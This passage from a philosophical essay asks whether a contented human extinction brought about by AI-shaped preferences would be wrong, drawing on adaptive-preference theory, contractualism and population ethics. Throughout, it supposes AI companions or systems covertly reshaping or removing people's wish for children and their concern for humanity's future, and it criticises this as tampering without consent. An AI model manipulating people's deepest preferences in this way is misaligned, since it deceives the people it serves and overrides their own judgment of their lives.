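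The couple might decide that they don't really want a baby. If they once wanted one and talked themselves out of it without noticing, their preference is adaptive by Elster's definition. People born two generations later might never want a baby, because they have hardly seen any. Elster's definition doesn't cover them, since they haven't given anything up, but Sen's account does, because it includes lifelong habituation. By Nussbaum's standard, they are also deprived if they have no realistic way of raising a family, however contented they feel.

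A society could prevent much of this by keeping very small schools open, using AI tutors, paying for fertility treatment and helping people who want families live near one another. But it might not, because most voters would have no use for these measures. Nussbaum describes an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that people's preferences can't by themselves justify laws and institutions, because laws and institutions help to create those preferences. For example, if a town closes its school because nobody wants children, and young people then don't want children partly because the town has no school, the closure has helped to create the preference used to justify it.

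This problem could also arise if AI had not shaped anyone's preferences. People might reflect freely and then stop having children over several generations. The later generations would face the same lack of partners, schools and other parents, and some of them would probably come to want no children because of it. Their preferences might then be adaptive even though the original decision was not. An extinction in which births stopped all at once would avoid this, since nobody would be born into those conditions.

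It would be hard to tell whether a particular group had adapted. The LibreTexts chapter cites Tania Burchardt's research on a large group of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so. Researchers could check whether the wish for children was similarly weaker where partners and schools were scarce. But the chapter also cites David Clark, a development researcher who found only limited support for claims of widespread adaptation.

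An experiment would be more convincing. Young volunteers could spend a few years in a community with many families while researchers tracked whether they started to want children. If most didn't, that would be decent evidence that their preference wasn't just a response to a scarcity of families. If they did, a skeptic could say that living among parents had pressured them. The best evidence would come from people who had lived in both settings for a while and could move freely between them.

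### In defense of adaptive preferences

Giving up on what you can't have is often sensible, and some philosophers think there is nothing generally wrong with it. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn fails to show that covertly formed preferences are defective. He holds that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates these from the rest. For example, a man might have wanted four children, never met the right person, and come to love his work as a teacher. He may love it partly because he has no family, but it would be unkind and probably wrong to tell him that his happiness is a sign of a problem.

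This standard works well for the teacher because his judgment is reasonably independent of whatever kept him from having a family. It works less well for someone whose AI companion has influenced how she judges her life. Bruckner admits that philosophers still have to work out what sort of reflection should count, and AI makes this work more urgent.

Elizabeth Barnes worries about whose preferences get labelled adaptive. Many disabled people say they value being disabled, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. According to *The Minority Body*, a review of her book on disability, she thinks the most relevant account is Sen and Nussbaum's, on which an adaptive preference is one that results from limited options and favors something suboptimal. A critic who applies the label must therefore assume that disability is suboptimal, which the disabled person denies. Barnes thinks dismissing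 people's testimony in this way does them an injustice.

Contented childless people could make the same complaint. If a childless woman says her life is good and a critic answers that she has only adapted, the critic seems to have assumed that a life without children is worse. Khader agrees in *Adaptive Preferences* that what looks like adaptation may be a different idea of the good life. She recommends assuming that people generally want to flourish, and looking for barriers in their circumstances before finding fault with their wants.

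This reply is a reason to trust people's judgments of their own lives, but it doesn't excuse whoever changed those lives. Barnes denies that her view makes it acceptable to cause disability in other people. Likewise, even if childless lives are as good as parents' lives, it could still be wrong for an AI to make people childless without asking them. Her argument is also weaker late in the decline, when the concern is people's opportunities. A critic can point out that a town has no school or fertility clinic without assuming anything about how good its residents' lives are.

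Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. This is plausible for the village women in Andhra Pradesh. Their malnutrition would have been just as bad if they had minded it all along, so their adapting to it isn't what made it bad. Similarly, one can object to a deceptive companion because it deceives people, and to the loss of schools because it leaves people without them. Calling the resulting preference adaptive adds little to either objection.

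*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies that some adaptive preferences do involve a distinctive error in reasoning. The fox makes a mistake, because a grape's height has nothing to do with how sour it is. The 46-year-old makes a similar one if she takes being too old for parenthood as evidence that it would have been tedious. But that mistake is about the life she didn't have, and it doesn't show that the life she has is bad or that she is wrong to enjoy it. Dorsey seems right about most of what matters in the five cases.

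Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and good from another. Her argument concerns transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about. Suppose a thirty-year-old could either spend the next twenty years with a companion or start a family, and either choice would transform her. At thirty, starting a family might be better for her. At fifty, after twenty years with the companion, staying with it might be better for her than becoming a parent. Terlazzo thinks this can happen on all the most widely defended theories of welfare.

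If she is right, we can regret that an AI shaped someone's wants and still have no reason to change them back. The useful time to intervene would be before the wants change, perhaps by telling a thirty-year-old how other people's lives with companions have turned out. The last generation's contentment could also be good for them but poor evidence of whether their grandparents chose well.

### Adaptation to being alive

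Benatar uses the idea of adaptation against people who are glad to be alive. He thinks most people, like the widows in the Calcutta survey, have much worse lives than they believe. They don't notice because they remember good things more easily than bad ones, expect too much of the future, get used to hardship, and compare themselves with other people, who have most of the same troubles. Evolution would favor this optimism, since people who found life unbearable would probably leave fewer descendants.

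Dismissing the last generation's contentment as adaptation may also cast doubt on people who are glad to have had children or to have been born. If satisfied childless people are unreliable judges of their own lives, perhaps satisfied parents are too. Parents can't return a child, so they have a strong motive to decide that having one was worth it. Gladness at having been born can't pass Elster's test, which requires that a person be free to do otherwise, because nobody can choose never to have been born. Failing that test doesn't show that a preference is adaptive, but it leaves the possibility open.

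The argument is also awkward for Benatar, who would like humanity to end gently. If contentment is poor evidence that a life is good, the last people's contentment is poor evidence that their lives, or the ending, went well.

The best reply to Benatar is that Sen had evidence in the widows' case. He could compare what widows said about their health with what was known about their food and medical care. Benatar has no comparable measure of how bad life is that his opponents would accept. He can point to pain, illness and frustration, but people who are glad to be alive already know about these and think love or interesting work outweighs them. Without an independent reason to think people are worse off than they believe, one could dismiss almost anyone's satisfaction as adaptation. Critics of the last generation need such a reason too.

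### AI-shaped and ordinary childlessness

Two women might both be childless and contented at fifty, though one spent her thirties with an AI companion and the other spent hers with friends and a demanding job. Anyone who thinks only the first woman's preference for no children is defective has to find a relevant difference between them.

Elster's account doesn't provide one. Either woman has an adaptive preference if she once wanted children, came to think she couldn't have them, and unconsciously stopped wanting them. Sen and Nussbaum would ask whether each woman had a real opportunity to start a family, and the answer might be the same for both. The woman with the demanding job may even have had less opportunity.

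Khader's account does no better if the complaint is childlessness itself. If having no children conflicts with basic flourishing, the objection applies to both women, and also to nuns and many other happy people without children. One could say instead that the companion user lacks close human relationships, which are part of basic flourishing. That is more plausible, but it is an objection to isolation. It would apply to a lonely workaholic who had never spoken to an AI, but not to a companion user who also had good friends.

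Colburn's account comes closest to distinguishing the two women. An AI companion may rely on methods that would stop working if the user understood them, while friends usually don't. But many companions might not work that way, and on Colburn's account a choice based on honest enjoyment would not count as an adaptive preference.

So none of these accounts gives a reason to object to AI-shaped childlessness as such that doesn't also apply to ordinary childlessness. They support narrower objections to hidden persuasion and to leaving later generations no real chance of a family. A society could address both without pressing anyone to want children. It could require disclosure of how AI companions hold people's attention, and keep schools, clinics and ways of meeting partners available long after most people had stopped using them. If later generations had all of this and still preferred not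 to have children, it would be hard to call their preference sour grapes.

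## Whether everyone's consent would make extinction permissible

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks humanity could die out without anyone acting wrongly, provided that everyone freely accepted extinction and nobody violated anyone's rights in the process. Her claim does not address how bad extinction would be.

### Who could object

Finneron-Burns uses a test from contractualism, the theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon imagines fully informed people, free from threats, trying to agree on general rules of behavior. Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that none of them could reasonably reject.

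*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) describes two of the limits Scanlon places on the reasons people can give for rejecting a rule. First, the reason has to come from somebody's own interests, so nobody can reject a rule just because it would make the universe a poorer place. Second, people have to object as individuals, so a thousand people with mild headaches can't combine their complaints to outweigh one person's broken leg.

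One objection to a rule that allows everybody to stop having children is that it would prevent millions of good lives. Finneron-Burns replies that "we can only wrong someone who did, does or will actually exist". If everybody does stop, the children they might have had never exist, so the rule burdens none of them. She also denies that existence is an interest, since a person has to exist before having any interests. And if failing to create someone wronged them, everybody would be acting wrongly all the time, because every child conceived leaves thousands of other possible children unconceived.

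The loss of science, art and rational life might be great, but it doesn't count either, because it burdens nobody once everyone is gone. People alive beforehand might grieve over it, and their grief would count, but only as distress.

Pain, early death and distress are different because they happen to real people, who can reject a rule that imposes them. Even then, others may have stronger reasons to favour the rule. Finneron-Burns discusses Crake, a Margaret Atwood character who sets out to kill humanity to protect the environment. Perhaps nature matters so much to Crake that protecting it counts as a personal reason, but his victims' reasons not to die would surely outweigh it.

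These objections no longer apply if nobody suffers, dies early or minds the ending. Finneron-Burns concludes that extinction would not be wrong if everyone alive while it took place freely accepted it and it involved no other violation of rights. She doubts this would ever happen.

Everyone's consent has to include that of later generations. Finneron-Burns considers a generation that chooses to have infertile children. The parents may be happy with their decision, but the children have to live with it and had no say. If the parents altered embryos that would have grown into fertile adults, the children have an obvious complaint. If the parents selected embryos that were already infertile, those particular children could never have been born fertile. They may still have a complaint, because on Finneron-Burns's view an act can wrong people without making them worse off.

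### What the five endings would need

The unshaped case comes closest to meeting her conditions, especially if births stop all at once, because everyone affected except children can then take part in the decision. A girl who is five when births stop is too young to accept the end of humanity, and at twenty-five she may badly want a baby. In a slow decline, each of thirty generations has to accept it.

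In the companion case, most people never consider the end of humanity, and by the time anyone asks how they feel about being the last generation, the outcome is already settled. They are satisfied, so they have no complaint about distress. But they can be satisfied with the outcome without having agreed to it, just as a tenant who likes a new apartment may never have agreed to leave the old one.

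The virtual-life case could be universally voluntary if people understood that their choices, taken together, would end humanity. If the simulated children have feelings, their interests would count too, and the ending would have to be acceptable to them. In the upload case, everyone has to accept the ending, including those who distrust uploading and watch their friends upload one by one.

The engineered case involves no distress, but only because the AI removed the desires that would have caused it. Nobody freely accepted that.

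### When the AI removes the complaint

Suppose births have almost stopped and half the population is heartbroken. By Finneron-Burns's reasoning, their distress counts against whatever is causing the decline. An AI could respond by helping people have families, or it could alter the heartbroken half so that they no longer mind. The second option might be much easier, and it would also end the distress. If an AI can pass a test of wrongness by altering the people it would otherwise wrong, the test gives them very little protection.

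Contractualists can reply that altering people's wishes itself needs a justification. The rule would be something like "an AI may remove a person's deepest wishes without asking, so long as the person is happy afterwards". Anyone with deep wishes has a strong reason to reject that rule. A woman who wanted children had this reason before the AI changed her, and her later happiness doesn't cancel it. Similarly, a surgeon who operates without permission can't excuse it by saying the patient was asleep and felt nothing.

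So people can still object to the AI shaping their preferences, but humanity's extinction adds nothing to that complaint. It would be much the same kind of complaint if the AI had removed everybody's love of music. The number of people affected doesn't change this much, since people have to object as individuals. Scanlon does let numbers matter when the harms to each person are comparable, as Plackovic (2022) notes in *Why (Even) an Anti-Natalist Should Accept a Duty to Procreate*, so altering a billion people may be worse than altering one. But even if eight billion people complained, their complaints would be about lost wishes. Anyone who thinks the engineered case is terrible mainly because humanity ends needs a different argument.

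The complaint is weaker in the companion case. People would have good reason to reject a rule that let companies exploit lonely users or hide how their products hold attention. They seem to have less reason to reject a rule that let companies sell enjoyable companions honestly, even if some customers lose interest in family life. Companies that followed the second rule might wrong nobody, even if births stopped.

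An AI could also ask for people's consent before changing their preferences. If everybody on Earth, well informed and under no pressure, requested a drug to remove their wish for children, nobody could complain that the AI had tampered with them. Whether the resulting extinction would be voluntary for everyone depends on what they knew about one another's requests. A man might take the drug because his longing for children makes him miserable, while assuming that other people will keep humanity going.

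### Private choices and a shared ending

Even if every decision not to have a child is voluntary, nobody may want the result. Suppose each person gains 1 point by staying childless and values humanity's survival at 50 points. No single birth decides whether humanity survives. Each person then faces these payoffs:

| | Enough other people have children | Too few other people have children |
|---|---|---|
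| Have a child | 50 | 0 |
| Stay childless | 51 | 1 |

Whatever others do, each person scores 1 point more by staying childless than by having children. If everyone reasons this way, humanity dies out and each person gets 1 point instead of the 50 they could have had if everyone had children. Nobody forced or deceived them, and all of them would have voted against extinction.

The assumption that no single birth matters is less accurate in a smaller population. If *p* is the chance that one more birth saves humanity, having a child is worthwhile only if 50*p* is greater than 1, so *p* must be above 2%. Among billions of people, *p* is practically zero. It would rise as the population shrank, but by the time it reached 2%, there might be too few people left for humanity to recover.

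People could solve this problem without forcing anybody to have children. Suppose humanity survives if half of them become parents. A tax of 1 point on everyone would provide 2 points for each parent. Parents would then have 51 points and everybody else 50, whereas otherwise each person would have 1. Real parenthood is a loss of more than 1 point for many people and a joy to others, but the example shows why an extinction that nobody wants may call for collective action even if everyone chooses freely.

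An AI could remove the conflict by lowering the 50 to 0, so that people no longer care whether humanity survives. They would still stay childless, humanity would still die out, and each person would still end up with 1 point. Everyone opposed this outcome before the change, but afterwards nobody would have lost anything by their own standards.

To make people content with extinction, the AI would have to remove nearly all of their concern for humanity's future. If it lowered the value of survival from 50 to 10, people would still stay childless when left to themselves, but they would also still support the tax, which would leave parents with 11 points and everyone else with 10. They would support it as long as they valued survival at more than 1. So an AI that made people only somewhat less concerned would leave them in a trap they wanted to escape.

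This suggests asking people two separate questions before AI has had much influence on their answers: whether they want children and whether they want humanity to end. A unanimous vote for extinction taken after the AI has lowered the 50 to 0 would mostly measure how effectively the AI had changed people's preferences.

### People who still want children

It seems unlikely that everyone would agree. Knutsson (2022) defends the right of people who think extinction is the lesser evil to argue for their view openly, but grants that childlessness on the scale needed for extinction might be unrealistic. If the people who still want families are numerous and can find one another, they will keep humanity going and the question won't arise. The difficult case is the one in which some people still want families but are too few or can't find one another.

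Suppose the population has fallen to 40,000 after a long decline at one child per woman, and one person in a thousand, or 40 people, wants a family. If everyone lives to 80, only about seven of them are between 20 and 40, and they may be spread over several continents. Most of them will probably never have children, even though nobody forbids it.

On Scanlon's approach, the other 39,960 can't override them just by outvoting them, but the majority's interests count too. A man who wants a family can't demand that somebody have a child with him, because almost anyone could reasonably reject a rule that required it. He has a much better claim to things that burden other people little, such as a fertility clinic, help in meeting the other six, and a school if they settle in the same town. If the majority refuses these, it wrongs him. If it provides them and he still finds nobody, he has suffered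 a misfortune and the extinction isn't voluntary for everyone, but it's hard to identify a neighbor who has done anything wrong.

Gheaus's argument in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations* (2016) could give him a stronger claim. She assumes that every child has a right to adequate prospects in life. For a child who could become an adequate parent, these include the resources to raise children justly. Raising children justly means leaving them enough to raise children of their own, and so on for every later generation. Adults therefore owe the children already alive a world that can support human life indefinitely, even if people who may never be born have no rights.

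In a short essay based on that article, Gheaus contrasts our world, where generations overlap and we raise our own successors, with an imaginary one where each generation appears only after the last has gone. A generation in that imaginary world could use up everything and end humanity without doing anyone an injustice.

Gheaus's argument is about resources and the environment, but it seems reasonable to extend it to partners and playmates. Near the end of a comfortable decline, a couple might have a good house, plenty of food and a robot to help with the baby. But their daughter might never meet another child, and would have little chance of raising one herself. Gheaus thinks people commit an injustice if they foreseeably, and without good excuse, leave somebody to choose between giving up a fundamental interest and violating other people's rights. The couple face a similar choice, because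 they can either give up parenthood or pass the same problem on to their daughter.

Gheaus's argument relies on many people continuing to want children, which she treats as a safe assumption. An AI that changed everyone's desires would make that assumption false. She could reply that parenthood is a fundamental interest even for people who don't want it, but that claim is harder to defend to a 25-year-old who has never felt she was missing anything.

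### Claims of people who would never exist

An AI can make living people content with extinction, but it can't make people who never come to exist content. If they have claims, those claims remain however thoroughly the AI shapes the preferences of the living. Finneron-Burns thinks they have none, but Beard and Kaczmarek argue that contractualists don't have to agree with her.

Beard and Kaczmarek build on a suggestion in Parfit's late work that a happy life can be good for the person who lives it even though it isn't better for that person than never existing. Two people who decide against having a child make nobody worse off, but they pass up something that would have been good for someone. Beard and Kaczmarek ask why Scanlon's test should recognize only burdens and ignore missing benefits of this kind. They don't treat missing out on existence as a burden like a life with nothing good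 in it, because that would lead to paralysis. Almost any rule affects which people are born, so for every rule there would be somebody who never existed because of it and could object.

They point to lives that would be bad. Finneron-Burns would probably agree that creating a child who will only suffer wrongs the child, even though the harm comes from being brought into existence. So a benefit can't be dismissed just because it comes from being brought into existence.

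There is an important difference between the two situations, though, because the suffering child exists and can demand an explanation, while the happy child who is never conceived can't. Beard and Kaczmarek respond that the happy child, if conceived, would be glad to exist, and that ignoring this disregards the child's interests. Whether this persuades someone probably depends on whether they already think a person can have a complaint about a world in which that person never exists.

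Another problem is that people can't create everyone who might be glad to live. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest giving possible people's claims less weight than those of actual people. A woman's interest in not being pregnant could then easily outweigh a possible child's interest in being born. Claims this weak might not make anyone's childlessness wrong, but they could still be a reason for a society to make parenthood easier. Beard and Kaczmarek don't think their arguments would force Finneron-Burns to change her mind, and they call her position legitimate but only one of several open to a contractualist.

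Possible people would have the same claims in all five cases. If those claims explain why extinction is wrong, they don't make the engineered case any worse than the unshaped one.

### Claims of the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong the people who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity. In their example, Jeff needs a liver transplant, and a stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Many people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard think a generation that let humanity die out would similarly waste the sacrifices it had benefited from.

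Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022). She thinks it is unclear what realizing the full benefits of a sacrifice means, and says the argument assumes without support that people benefit from being brought into existence. She also denies that squandering the benefits of a sacrifice betrays anyone's trust. Suppose you give your neighbors a million dollars, hoping they will spend it on their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen instead. They haven't betrayed you, because they never agreed to your plan.

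Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbors do betray a kind of trust, though they may have a good enough excuse. They argue that how worthwhile a sacrifice is depends on how much good comes of it, so losing the future can make it less worthwhile even if it has already done a lot of good. They say their argument assumes only that good lives are good for the people who live them. The complaint comes from the dead, who made sacrifices partly so that there would be such lives.

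This argument is most convincing when applied to people who had the distant future in mind. A soldier who died to protect his family got much of what he wanted if they lived happily, and it would be strange to tell his great-great-granddaughter that she owes it to him to have a child. Someone who spent a career trying to prevent nuclear war for the sake of the next thousand generations has a better claim.

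Kaczmarek and Beard say that nobody, including the dead, can oblige others to accept a greater sacrifice than they accepted themselves. That limit doesn't rule out much, since many of the dead gave their lives. But they also say that obligations to the past should decide what we do only if they broadly fit our long-term interests and our idea of a good life. If AI gave everyone an idea of the good life that had no room for children, the obligation would no longer fit and would lose much of its force, even though the dead had sacrificed just as much. Kaczmarek and Beard could avoid this by asking what people thought a good life was before AI changed their minds. They would then need to say how far back to look, which gets difficult after several generations of AI influence.

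### Whether anyone has a duty to have children

Some philosophers deny that anyone has a duty to have children for humanity's sake. Narveson (1967) argued that even utilitarianism does not imply a duty to produce happy children, noting that Bentham and Mill did not tell people to produce as much pleasure as possible by whatever means. In *On the survival of mankind*, Narveson (1983) treats survival as a shared interest rather than a duty, and rejects coercion to secure it. More recently, in *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson says that people should have children if they want and can afford them, the children can expect decent lives, and nobody else gets hurt. On this view, humanity lasts as long as enough people want it to. People who stop wanting it to last have broken no obligation, though anyone who tampered with their preferences may have done so.

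Gheaus (2015) disagrees in *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?*, arguing that people have a collective responsibility to have enough children to prevent the great harm that depopulation would cause. Plackovic recounts her main example, a country where everybody depends on wells. Volunteers have always dug and maintained the wells for fair pay, but now nobody new wants the job. If nothing changes, everyone will die of thirst in twenty years, including people who are now children. It seems plausible that the community must get somebody to dig. Gheaus thinks the same could be true of having children, because people need a next generation to grow food and provide care.

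Unlike a duty to dig wells, a duty to have children would require some people to go through pregnancy. Plackovic reports that Gheaus considers three objections to enforcing such a duty. Pregnancy carries medical risks and takes away a woman's control over her body. Raising a child takes years that people might want to spend on other things. And children born out of duty may feel unloved. Gheaus thinks forced childbearing would have a serious moral drawback but finds none of the objections decisive. In Gheaus's view, if people voluntarily stopped having children, states could legitimately offer incentives and perhaps even use coercion.

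Plackovic would go further, arguing that the discomfort of a normal pregnancy can't outweigh somebody else's interest in not dying of thirst. Plackovic would exempt women whose pregnancies would be dangerous, much as armies exempt disabled men from conscription. This argument understates what a state would do to a woman by forcing her to carry a child, even if the pregnancy went smoothly. It also moves quickly from a collective duty to an individual one. A country that needs more children could first pay parents well, share the work of raising children and welcome immigrants, although immigration can't help if births are falling everywhere.

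Plackovic also recounts the philosopher Saul Smilansky's eight arguments for a duty to have children, including that doing so keeps a way of life going and avoids burdening later generations. Smilansky ends up defending only a fairly limited claim, that people may have a duty to have at least one child in extreme circumstances, when the alternative is a great harm or a grave moral failure. A contented extinction is an extreme circumstance, but whether it is a great harm is still in dispute.

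The duty that Gheaus defends doesn't obviously apply to contented extinction. She is worried about people left without food or care, and in this case machines provide both. Plackovic acknowledges that automating production could remove the duty, since it exists only because people need other people to meet their basic needs. The same technology might also remove the objections to enforcing the duty. Gheaus says that machines able to carry a pregnancy from start to finish would remove the objection about women's bodies, and robot nannies could take over much of child-rearing. But a society with robot nannies would probably also have robot nurses for the old, so the duty would lapse at about the time it became easy to fulfill.

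## How bad the ending is if only welfare counts

An ending that wrongs nobody could still be much worse than humanity continuing. If only welfare makes one outcome better than another, how bad the ending is depends on whether the last people are as well off as they feel, and on whether the absence of later generations is a loss.

### Whether contented people are well off

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, friendly aliens offer it to everyone. You would plug in for the rest of your life and forget you had. You might seem to write a great poem, or to love someone who loved you back, and it would feel exactly like the real thing. A hedonist should think this life is better for you than an ordinary one with less pleasure. Most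 people say they wouldn't plug in, and many philosophers concluded from this that hedonism is false.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked 79 students Nozick's original question, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. But about a third of those who refused to plug in ignored some part of the story. For example, some worried that the machine would break down, and some felt responsible for other people, even though those people could have plugged in too.

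The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when he told them nothing about their lives outside, 50% when he said they would be a rich artist in Monaco, and only 13% when he said they would be in prison.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13% figure, the least informative of the three, because hardly anyone would swap a pleasant life for a prison cell, whatever they thought about reality. The other two figures are stronger evidence against Nozick, because if people cared about reality as much as the 84% figure suggests, well over half should have chosen to leave. But each group had only 24 students, so for a group that split evenly, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

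De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. Weijers tested this by asking students whether a stranger should choose reality or life in a machine. The stranger had already spent half his life in the machine, so neither choice would preserve the status quo. Only 45% chose reality for him.

That is about 40 points lower than the share who chose reality for themselves, but status quo bias explains only part of the gap. In an earlier run, Weijers compared two versions about a stranger. In the ordinary version, 48% of people supported plugging in, compared with 60% when the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine. Most of the remaining gap came from choosing for someone else and from wording that gave people fewer distractions.

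A cleaner test compares two lives that feel exactly the same, one in the real world and one in a machine. Hedonism implies that they are equally good. In a study described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more than 90% of people thought a stranger should choose the real life, but they couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Even someone almost certain of hedonism would have a reason to pick the real life, since it has just as much pleasure and might turn out to be better. The surveys suggest that many people care about living in the real world, but that fewer would give up much pleasure for it than philosophers assumed.

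The virtual-life case is less disturbing than Nozick's machine because people know that their world is simulated and may share it with other real people. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, points out that users already find meaning and fulfillment in the virtual world Second Life. The companion case may involve more deception, if a man believes that his AI partner loves him when it feels nothing.

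AI could also change how people answer when asked whether they would plug into Nozick's experience machine. The best argument from the surveys is that if most people care about reality for its own sake, this is probably because reality makes a life go better. But if 95% of people said they would plug in after three generations of virtual lives, the most likely explanation would be that they had grown up that way, so their answers would be poor evidence that reality had never mattered.

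### A desire that someone creates and then satisfies

Desire theories seem to explain easily why plugging into Nozick's machine would be bad for anyone who wants to live in the real world. But this explanation would no longer apply if an AI changed people so that they no longer wanted that.

Derek Parfit gives the classic example in *Reasons and Persons*. He offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but Parfit gives you a lifetime's supply.

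Suppose your wish not to become an addict has a strength of 100, and each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10. If your welfare is the sum of your satisfied desires minus your frustrated ones, the drug makes up for the initial loss in ten days. After forty years you are about 146,000 points ahead.

Hardly anyone would accept this offer. Parfit thinks it is more plausible to count only *global* desires, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. Most people would prefer a life without the drug, even though the addict satisfies far more desires. If only global desires count, the drug makes those people worse off.

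A companion app can work in much the same way, except that people also enjoy it. A woman who wants another conversation every evening for thirty years, and always gets it, satisfies about 11,000 desires that the app helped to create. If welfare is a sum of satisfied desires, this counts heavily in the app's favor. If only global desires count, her welfare depends on whether she would prefer that whole life to one with a family.

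This is a better question, but AI can shape her answer to it too. Parfit's addict can look back and wish he had never accepted the first injection, but if an AI engineered people's preferences thoroughly enough, nobody could look back with regret. Desire theorists then have to choose, as Carroll and colleagues do, between what people wanted before the change and what they want after it.

Removing a desire is also different from adding one. Suppose an AI removes the desire for children from two people. One would have had the children she wanted, so she loses a desire that would have been satisfied. The other would never have found a partner, so the AI spares him years of frustration. A theory that adds up desires implies that the same change harms her and benefits him.

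For hedonists, if the last people's lives are full of pleasure and nearly free of pain, they are well off in all five cases, provided that uploads can feel anything. Objective-list theorists have to look at each case separately. If their list includes loving another person, many people in the companion case miss out, while childless people in the unshaped case may have plenty of love. If it includes raising children, everybody in the last generation misses out, with or without AI.

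### One last generation or a hundred more

Suppose the last people really are well off, and even better off than they would have been if humanity had continued. The following comparison uses made-up welfare scores. The same people are the last generation in one case and the first of a hundred generations in the other.

| | Humanity continues | Contented extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100 generations of 10 billion | 1 generation of 10 billion |
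| Welfare of each person | 50 | 70 |
| Total welfare | 50 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| Average welfare | 50 | 70 |

On the total view, contented extinction is worse by 49.3 trillion points. Each of the last people would need a welfare of 5,000 to make up for the missing generations.

On the total view, a future of 60 trillion people whose lives are each worth 1 point is better than a future of one trillion people at 50 points each, because 60 trillion points is more than 50 trillion. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion, and many people reject the total view because of it.

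The size of the loss also depends on how good future lives would be. Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that extinction is bad only because of the welfare that future people would have had. He accepts that extinction would be better than continuing if every future life were miserable. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites a survey in which about 84% of people described themselves as very or quite happy. This is some reason to expect future welfare to be positive overall, but it is weak evidence about lives a thousand years from now.

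The total also includes animals' welfare. Mogensen notes that American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and that many people think these birds' lives are worse than never existing. If factory farming ended with humanity, that would count in favor of extinction. There might also be more wild animals without us, and researchers disagree about whether their lives are good on balance. So someone could accept the total view and still be unsure whether human extinction would be a loss.

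The average view should count everyone who has ever lived. Suppose 100 billion people lived in the past, at an average welfare of 20. If humanity continues, the average over all of history is about 47. If it ends with the contented generation, the average is only about 25, because there are too few contented people to raise it much. With these numbers, the average view favors continuing. It seems to favor contented extinction only if past people are left out, since 70 is more than 50.

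Mogensen cites a general result by Tarsney and Thomas. If the population that exists regardless of our choice is very large, the average view works roughly as if each new life counted only for the amount by which it exceeds that population's average. Call this average *b*. In billions of points, continuing is better if

1,000(50 − *b*) > 10(70 − *b*)

which is true whenever *b* is below about 49.8. The population might include wild animals as well as past humans, and if so, *b* is probably much lower than that. The average view is therefore much less favorable to contented extinction than it first appears.

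On a person-affecting view, contented extinction is better. Everyone in the last generation gains 20 points, and nobody who ever exists in that outcome is worse off. The other 990 billion people never exist, so the ending can't be worse for them.

### Whether adding happy people is neutral

Many people feel that it is good to make people happy but neither good nor bad to make more happy people. This intuition seems to support contented extinction, because the 990 billion later lives would add no value, and each person in the first generation would lose 20 points if humanity continued.

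That conclusion assumes that a bad thing combined with a neutral thing must be bad overall. An argument by the philosopher John Broome, which Mogensen explains, shows that people with the intuition have good reason to reject this assumption. The argument can use the same numbers, with one extra outcome:

- In *extinction*, 10 billion people live at 70.
- In the *unequal future*, the same 10 billion live at 70, and 990 billion later people live at 1.
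- In the *equal future*, all one trillion people live at 50.

If adding lives worth living is neutral, the unequal future isn't worse than extinction, because it differs only by adding such lives. The equal future is better than the unequal one, because it has the same people, perfect equality and a total of 50 trillion points instead of 1.69 trillion. So the equal future can't be worse than extinction, even though each member of the first generation loses 20 points.

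Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because adding neutral lives can cancel out a real loss. It can also cancel out a gain. By a similar argument, if humanity's survival had some further benefit for the first generation, adding the later lives could stop that benefit from making survival better overall. People who think adding happy lives is neutral therefore can't easily conclude that extinction is better or that it is worse. Broome takes this as a reason to give up the intuition, but others keep it and accept that some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as each other.

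### McMahan and Roberts on why extinction seems bad

In *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan observes that most of us don't think we have to have children just because they would have good lives. Yet he thinks human extinction would be the worst outcome that could realistically happen. He tried to explain why in 2024, and Roberts replied in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025).

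McMahan starts with a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover that closely resembles contented extinction. Everyone alive can take a pill that makes their life as good as possible but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's illustrative numbers, people living now would have a welfare of 10 if everyone took the pill and 8 if many didn't. Any later people would have a welfare of 10.

McMahan thinks taking the pill would make things worse. Since taking it is better for everybody alive, he concludes that it must be worse because of the people who would otherwise have lived. He thinks those people matter for their own sakes, not just as contributors to a total. Like Beard and Kaczmarek, he also thinks a good life benefits the person who lives it.

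Roberts agrees that possible people matter and that existing can benefit them, but she denies that this is enough to make extinction bad. On her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. If a car hits a child, the loss counts because the child exists. A child who is never conceived also misses out on something, but that loss doesn't make the outcome worse because the child never exists in it.

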